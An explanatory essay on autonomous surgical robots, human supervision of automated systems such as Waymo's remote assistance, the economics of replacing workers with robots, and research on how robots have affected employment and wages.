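The surgeon controls every movement of most surgical robots. With a system such as da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and small instruments inside the patient copy the movements. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, explains that the machine filters out tremor and provides a three-dimensional view, but makes no decisions. Most commercial systems had no autonomy in early 2026, according to another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. The surgeon is usually in the same room as the patient, so the delay between hand and instrument is tiny. If the robot fails, the team can remove the instruments and continue by hand.

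In 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University showed that a robot could do a substantial part of an operation by itself. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues tested the robot on gallbladders taken from dead pigs. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close a duct and an artery with clips and cut between the clips. The team divided this phase into 17 tasks, including gripping, clipping, cutting and changing tools.

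SRT-H has two policies, both trained by imitation. The upper policy uses camera images to choose the next instruction in plain language, and the lower one turns that instruction into movements. If an instrument ends up in the wrong place, the upper policy can issue a correction, such as moving one arm a little to the left, before the robot continues. Training such policies requires recordings of mistakes as well as good work. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same phase of the operation, has over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, totaling about 20 hours and including deliberate recovery movements.

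The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that it had not trained on, without human intervention. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science. This ability is important because a robot that can detect and undo its mistakes doesn't need to make every movement perfectly.

In a living patient, some of those 48 mistakes might have caused bleeding before the robot could correct them. The robot operated on dead gallbladders, which don't bleed or move with breathing. The experiment covered only the clipping and cutting, not the full operation ZME Science described, and the team claims only "step-level autonomy". Eight successes also leave a lot of doubt about reliability, because a robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

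The lead author, Ji Woong Kim, told The Robot Report that the work shows AI models can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy. The work shows that this is plausible, but proving it would take hundreds of operations on living animals and then on people. Hospitals would presumably start with a surgeon watching the robot, ready to take over. This is less safe than it sounds, because people are bad at monitoring a machine and staying ready to step in.

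### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with its human operators. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, so the operator's remaining work is often the hardest part. The operator also gets less practice. Someone who used to run a chemical plant by hand every day may now do so only in an emergency, when conditions are least familiar.

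Watching an automatic system is hard. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The better the machine, the less there is to see, and the more likely the person is to miss a serious failure. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

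People also need time to take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly can't prepare like this. In a driving simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A surgeon would have much less time than that to take over from a robot that was about to cut an artery.

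Remote assistance avoids the problem of vigilance, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving well, but it makes the lack of context worse. The worker sees a new scene from a different car at least every few minutes and has seconds to understand it.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport safety agency, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

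A slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence probably didn't cause the worker's error, though Markey's office asks about both. The worker was in the United States, and a delay of 0.15 seconds would have made no difference because the bus had been standing there long enough for several other cars to pass. The office has better reason to doubt the companies' assurance that a car will reject bad advice. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it can't easily check a worker's answer about something its own software couldn't determine.

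Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so a human driver would not have guaranteed safety. But the car would have done better without remote help, as long as it had waited for the bus to leave. If remote staff answer 99% of such questions correctly and the fleet sends 1,000 a week, cars will act on ten wrong answers a week.

Remote assistance also can't prevent mistakes that the car doesn't detect. If the software wrongly classifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts the car to request help. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides nationwide.

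*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge started, warns against treating people mainly as a source of error. It argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without people's ability to vary what they do. Waymo's staff provide an example. After one of its cars hit a child near a school in California at up to 17 miles an hour, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. The worker could not have prevented the collision but was useful afterwards, when the task was to deal with an unusual situation rather than to react quickly.

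Companies have several ways to reduce the problems that Bainbridge described:

- **Make silence safe.** Aurora designs its trucks to reach a safe place even if no one answers, so a missing or distracted worker causes a delay and not a crash.
- **Keep skills fresh.** Waymo trains its staff on replays of real events and makes them qualify again every six months.
- **Limit fatigue.** May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. That is far longer than Mackworth's half hour, but its staff answer requests and don't just stare at a screen. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks.
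- **Limit what a person can do.** Tesla's 10-mile-an-hour cap means that a remote driver's mistake is less likely to injure anyone.

None of these would have stopped the car in Austin from acting on a wrong answer. A better rule would depend on how much harm each mistake could do. Waiting too long behind a school bus delays the trip by a minute or two, while passing it too early could kill a child. A company could let one worker tell a car to stay where it is, but require a second worker to confirm before the car passes something that might be a school bus. The second check would help less when the camera images are misleading, because both workers would be looking at the same images.

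## When does it pay to replace the worker?

It pays to replace a worker when a robot is cheaper for each finished task, including the cost of the people who step in when it fails. This is much harder to achieve than a robot that can do the task. Anthropic estimates that in September 2026 robots could do most physical tasks but were cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Even a robot that is cheaper may take over most of a job's tasks without eliminating the job.

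### How often can a cheap robot fail?

Take a worker who costs $30 an hour and packs 120 items an hour, at $0.25 each. A robot costs $8 an hour and packs only 40, at $0.20 each. Whenever it fails, someone spends two minutes putting things right, which costs $1. (All these numbers are invented.) If f is the robot's failure rate, its cost per item is

0.20 + f × 1.00

The robot's cost per item is below $0.25 only if it fails less than 5% of the time. It saves one cent an item if it succeeds 96% of the time, and four cents if it succeeds 99% of the time.

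The worker's pay matters as much. At $15 an hour, the same worker costs $0.125 an item, so the robot would cost more even if it never failed. In the index by Sartor and colleagues, potential exposure to robots ranges from 0.23 standard deviations above average in the lowest-paid group of occupations to 0.65 below in the highest-paid. Robots therefore often seem best suited to work where replacing a person saves the least money.

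Employers have the most to gain from replacing workers whose pay is high for the kind of work they do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation targets jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Workers who lose these jobs also lose that extra pay, which adds to the fall in their wages.

### Installation and idle time

The $8 leaves out a good deal. Say it covers the machine and its electricity for 4,000 hours a year, or $32,000. Installing and programming the robot costs $60,000, which the company spreads over five years at $12,000 a year. Maintenance adds $6,000 a year and insurance $2,000, so the total is $52,000. If this stays about the same however much the robot works, the cost per item depends on how busy it is:

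| How much the robot works | Cost per hour | Cost per item before failures | Highest failure rate at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours a year (one shift) | $26.00 | $0.65 | It never pays |
| 4,000 hours (two shifts) | $13.00 | $0.33 | It never pays |
| 6,000 hours (20 hours a day, 300 days) | $8.67 | $0.22 | 3.3% |
| 6,000 hours, but twice as fast | $8.67 | $0.11 | 14% |

Doubling the robot's speed makes it profitable at more than four times the failure rate, but a faster robot still loses money if it spends half the day waiting for a delivery.

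Installation and upkeep make up about a third of the total cost in the example, which may be too low. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) cites research that puts the share at about two-thirds for industrial robots. Most of the money goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain the machines.

The low average price of humanoid robots is a poor guide to the cost of one that can do a warehouse job, because about 70% of the robots in that average went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. According to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), manufacturers' revenue from humanoids in the first half of 2026 works out at about $29,600 a robot. Over three years of two-shift work, that is about $2.50 an hour, or $7.40 if installation and upkeep make up two-thirds of the full cost.

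Testing a robot can cost far more than the robot itself. Agility charges employers about $500,000 to test its Digit humanoid in their own operations. Digit has moved about 25,000 totes for the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy. At the full fee, a trial that moved that many totes would cost $20 per tote, compared with $0.30 for a worker who earns $30 an hour and moves 100 totes an hour. An employer who pays the fee is buying information about whether the robot will be useful later. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in factories or supply chains through 2028.

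Replacing workers with specialised machines pays off more easily. The price of Stretch, Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robot, works out at $15 to $25 an hour over five years of two-shift work, before installation and upkeep, so a busy warehouse could recover the cost. The case for automating haul trucks is even stronger, because a mine needs more than four drivers on 40-hour weeks to run one truck around the clock, and has to pay them to work somewhere remote.

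### A warehouse and an electrician's week

Suppose it costs $100,000 to prepare a robot for one kind of task. If the robot makes 3,000 picks a shift and works two shifts a day, 300 days a year, it makes 1.8 million picks in the first year, and the preparation costs less than six cents per pick. If the company can reuse the work across twenty similar sites, the cost falls to about a quarter of a cent per pick.

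An electrician might spend Monday finding out why a breaker keeps tripping in an old house, Tuesday wiring a kitchen and Wednesday moving a socket behind a built-in cupboard. If one of these jobs comes up 30 times a year, preparing a robot for it would cost about $670 a job, even with the expense spread over five years. The median American electrician earned roughly $30 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so two hours of an electrician's pay is about $60.

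The robot would also spend most of its time in a van. If it worked one hour on each of 250 days, the $52,000 a year from the earlier example would come to $208 an hour. Someone would have to drive it to each house and probably carry it upstairs. With an electrician already there, the robot would save only the minutes it works. Mistakes are also more serious. A dropped box takes two minutes to pick up, but a loose connection inside a wall can start a fire months later.

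Low volume has limited automation before. Automatic telephone exchanges were at first profitable only in larger markets, and spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. Low volume also protects violin makers' jobs, because even if their work could be automated, the market is too small to repay the attempt.

General-purpose robot models could change this calculation. A developer that spent $100 million teaching a model to do wiring could spread the cost over ten million jobs across a country, at $10 each, even if no two houses were alike. It would need many jobs in total, but not many at any one site. As of October 2026, however, such models still needed further training for each application. A general model also wouldn't reduce the time a robot spends idle in the van or the cost of each mistake.

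### O-rings and the last tasks in a job

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because the cold made one kind of component, a rubber seal called an O-ring, malfunction. The shuttle had thousands of other components. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used this as a model for any work in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. Leaving out machinery and other capital, his formula for output is

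output = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here n is the number of tasks, and each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after someone has done that task. B is the output per worker when every task is done perfectly. Because the q values are multiplied together, a firm can't make up for having one bad chef by hiring two bad ones.

Kremer developed the idea to explain differences in pay and productivity between rich and poor countries. David Autor applied it to automation in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). He argued that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

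Automating most of a job well can make the worker who does the rest more valuable. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and the value of the result depends on their qualities multiplied together. If nine of the tasks have a quality of 0.9, they preserve only 39% of the potential value (0.9⁹). If machines raise those nine to 0.99, they preserve 91%. Careful work on the tenth task is then worth 2.4 times as much, so an employer has reason to pay more for it. Cheap robots that do the nine tasks badly make the remaining worker less valuable.

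Kremer adds that when tasks happen one after another, firms put their most careful workers near the end, where a mistake wastes the most work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands. By the same logic, an unreliable robot should unpack the parts, while a person makes the last connections and inspects the product.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to the model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. If a kitchen fitter divides eight hours equally between measuring, cutting, fitting and finishing, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, the product of the four qualities is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine then measures and cuts just as well as the fitter did, the fitter has four hours for each remaining task, and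 the product rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. Even a machine half as good at measuring and cutting would leave the product at 1 × 1 × 4 × 4 = 16.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, and that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. The argument fits skilled handwork better than lifting, because extra care does not improve the result once a box is on the right shelf.

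It also leaves open how many people keep the job. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if 90% of a job is automated, everyone will do the other 10%. To avoid job losses, customers would then have to buy ten times as much. If they bought only three times as much, 70% of the jobs would disappear. Lower prices might persuade people to have more clothes altered or more rooms painted, but few households would have their homes rewired ten times as often.

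Pay depends partly on which tasks machines leave to people. Gans describes work by Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that when machines take the easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so wages can rise while employment falls. If machines take the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job and wages can fall. An electrician could face either change. A robot that pulled cables through walls would leave the difficult diagnosis, while software that diagnosed faults from a photograph would leave manual work that someone with much less training could do.

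The benefit to workers may also end suddenly. In one simulation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), with plenty of capital and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages climb until machines do about 80% of tasks. Wages start to collapse when that share reaches around 83%, and eventually fall by about 85%. The thresholds depend on the assumptions, but the rise and fall makes sense because the last human tasks are valuable only while machines can't do them.

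### Redesigning the work around the machine

The O-ring argument takes the list of tasks as fixed, but employers can change it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that decides which steps to give to AI and how to group the rest into jobs. Handing work between a person and a machine takes time, and so does checking the machine's work. A firm therefore does best when the machine performs several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one.

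For instance, a robot might do three packing steps in a row for 10 cents each, with one 10-cent inspection at the end, for a total of 40 cents. A person could do the middle step for 8 cents, but someone would then have to inspect the first step for another 10 cents before the person started, raising the total to 48 cents. Using the robot for all three steps would therefore be cheaper, even though a person does the middle one for less.

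Demirer and colleagues tested this with records of how people use AI in office work. AI tended to do neighbouring steps, and it did a smaller share of a job when the steps that suited it were scattered. A language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, and none of the data involved robots. The same pattern seems likely to hold for robots, though, because moving a half-finished object between a person and a machine is slower than passing on a document. An electrician's simple movements are scattered in this way, because they come between decisions about what to do next.

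Redesign can also remove the step that the robot can't do. A builder who can't find a robot to wire a finished house could buy factory-wired wall panels and have workers plug them together on site. A manufacturer can sell a sealed unit that people replace instead of repairing. Autor's windshield example shows the limit, because redesigning an assembly line doesn't change the cars already on the road. Repair in old buildings will probably resist redesign the longest, because nobody designed those buildings for robots.

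Forecasts that assume today's job boundaries will stay fixed are unreliable. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that studies making this assumption can misjudge automation's effect on workers in either direction.

### What industrial robots did to employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo produced the best-known estimate of how many jobs robots replace. They compared 722 local labour markets in the United States, called commuting zones, between 1990 and 2007. They couldn't simply compare places that bought many robots with places that bought few, because a struggling factory might both buy robots and lay people off. Instead, they estimated each zone's exposure from its industries, roughly as

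exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × rise in robots per 1,000 workers)

The figures for the rise in robots came from the same industries in Europe, where adoption was ahead of the United States and shouldn't reflect the troubles of any one American town. In a made-up example, if European carmakers added 30 robots per 1,000 workers, a zone with 20% of its jobs in car making would get 6 points of exposure from that industry, while a zone with 1% would get 0.3.

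In the affected zone, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* puts the local loss at about 6.6 jobs per robot. For the same increase in robots, the national estimates are a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, a 0.2-point drop in the share of people with jobs, and a 0.42% drop in wages. Besides factories, local shops and builders also lost jobs because they had fewer customers.

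The local figure is better supported than the national one. The most exposed zones had shown no unusual trend from 1970 to 1990, and the result held when Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for Chinese imports and checked that the car industry alone wasn't driving it. The national figure depends on a model, because a comparison between zones can't detect gains that all zones share, such as cheaper cars if robots in Detroit lower prices everywhere. The total was modest because American firms added only about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period.

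Other countries had different results. *German Robots*, by Südekum, Dauth and colleagues, found that each robot in Germany destroyed two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs fully made up for them. The published version, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), adds that people already in factory jobs became more likely to stay with their employer. The losses fell mostly on young people entering the labour market, which is easy to miss because nobody is dismissed.

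Japan's experience was more favourable. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that a 1% increase in robots caused by falling prices raised employment by 0.28%. Japanese nursing homes that used robots also had more staff, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021), but all the additional staff were non-regular workers, such as those on temporary or part-time contracts. The robots were meant to reduce the burden on carers, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of machines that could do the caring alone.

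A company's own hiring is poor evidence of whether robots replace workers. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarises research from France and Spain in which firms that adopted robots grew at their competitors' expense. A firm can therefore buy robots and hire more people while its rivals dismiss even more.

On average, studies find that robots have little effect on employment or wages. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found almost no relationship between robots and employment, though they found job losses in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. *Robots and wages* (2025) covers 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and also finds an average effect close to zero. It finds that research on the United States tends to select negative results, so the American losses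 may be somewhat smaller than published figures suggest.

The near-zero average may not hold for learned robots, because these studies cover scripted industrial robots. A machine that could stock shelves, clean offices and cook would compete with workers in the service jobs that absorbed Germany's losses. Learned robots might also bring larger productivity gains. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, reviewed 85 studies and found that industrial robots had raised productivity only slightly at best, which leaves little extra income to create jobs elsewhere.

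### Warehouses, trucks and building sites in 2026

Warehouses now have more robots and far more workers than they used to. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted about 1.87 million American warehouse and storage jobs in August 2026, up from 1.25 million in August 2019. Growing demand evidently created more work than robots took over. Seasonally adjusted employment fell by 1.7% in the year to August 2026, but weaker trade or earlier over-hiring could easily explain a decline that small.

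An industry can lose many jobs for reasons other than automation, as trucking has. American trucking companies cut 125,200 jobs between January 2023 and January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs* (2026). Far too few driverless trucks were on the road by then to explain a loss of that size.

Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) reports from official data that construction employed 8.37 million Americans in November 2026, 93,000 more than a year earlier. Much of the demand came from companies building new factories and AI data centres, and electricians were reportedly in short supply. AI has so far created work for electricians, but current demand doesn't show how long robots will be unable to replace them. House building had already slowed, and spending on data centres could fall too.

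Robots also create jobs. *Robots don't run themselves* (Bower, 2026) lists robot operators, field technicians, teleoperators, quality checkers and people who record training data. Bower reports that many companies keep a stable core of trained hourly staff and a flexible group of about the same size for new sites and trials. He thinks the workforce limits most projects more than the robot does, perhaps because he sells such staffing.

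These jobs will rarely replace all the ones a successful robot removes. If a robot needed as many paid hours of help as it saved, its owner would have no reason to buy it, unless the helpers earned much less or the robot kept someone out of danger. The new jobs may also go to different people. Driverless taxis need mechanics, for example, but a taxi driver who loses their job may not have a mechanic's skills.

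### Work kept human by preference or law

Some jobs may stay human even if a robot could do them more cheaply. Many parents will want a person to look after a toddler, and most mourners will want a person to lead a funeral. Laws can have the same effect. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so attendants there do what drivers do themselves almost everywhere else in the country.

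Such protection would probably be small, because it usually covers only part of a job. A hotel guest may want to talk to a receptionist but doesn't mind who washed the sheets. Licensing rules often require a qualified person to answer for the work, but one electrician could sign off wiring done by several robots. Once there are good accident records, an insurer can charge a robot manufacturer for liability cover as it charges a driver. People who prefer human work also change their minds when the difference in price is large. For example, most people who admire handmade furniture own little of it.

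Customers' preference for human workers could still affect many jobs. Health care and social assistance employ 24.0 million Americans, and restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses employ 16.9 million. Together that is about a quarter of all payroll jobs. If customers insisted on a person for a third of that work (an invented share), they would protect around 14 million jobs, less than a tenth of the total. The share might grow if robots made goods cheaper and households had more to spend on personal attention. It could also shrink as machines become familiar. Lifts once had operators, and many people now ride in driverless taxis.
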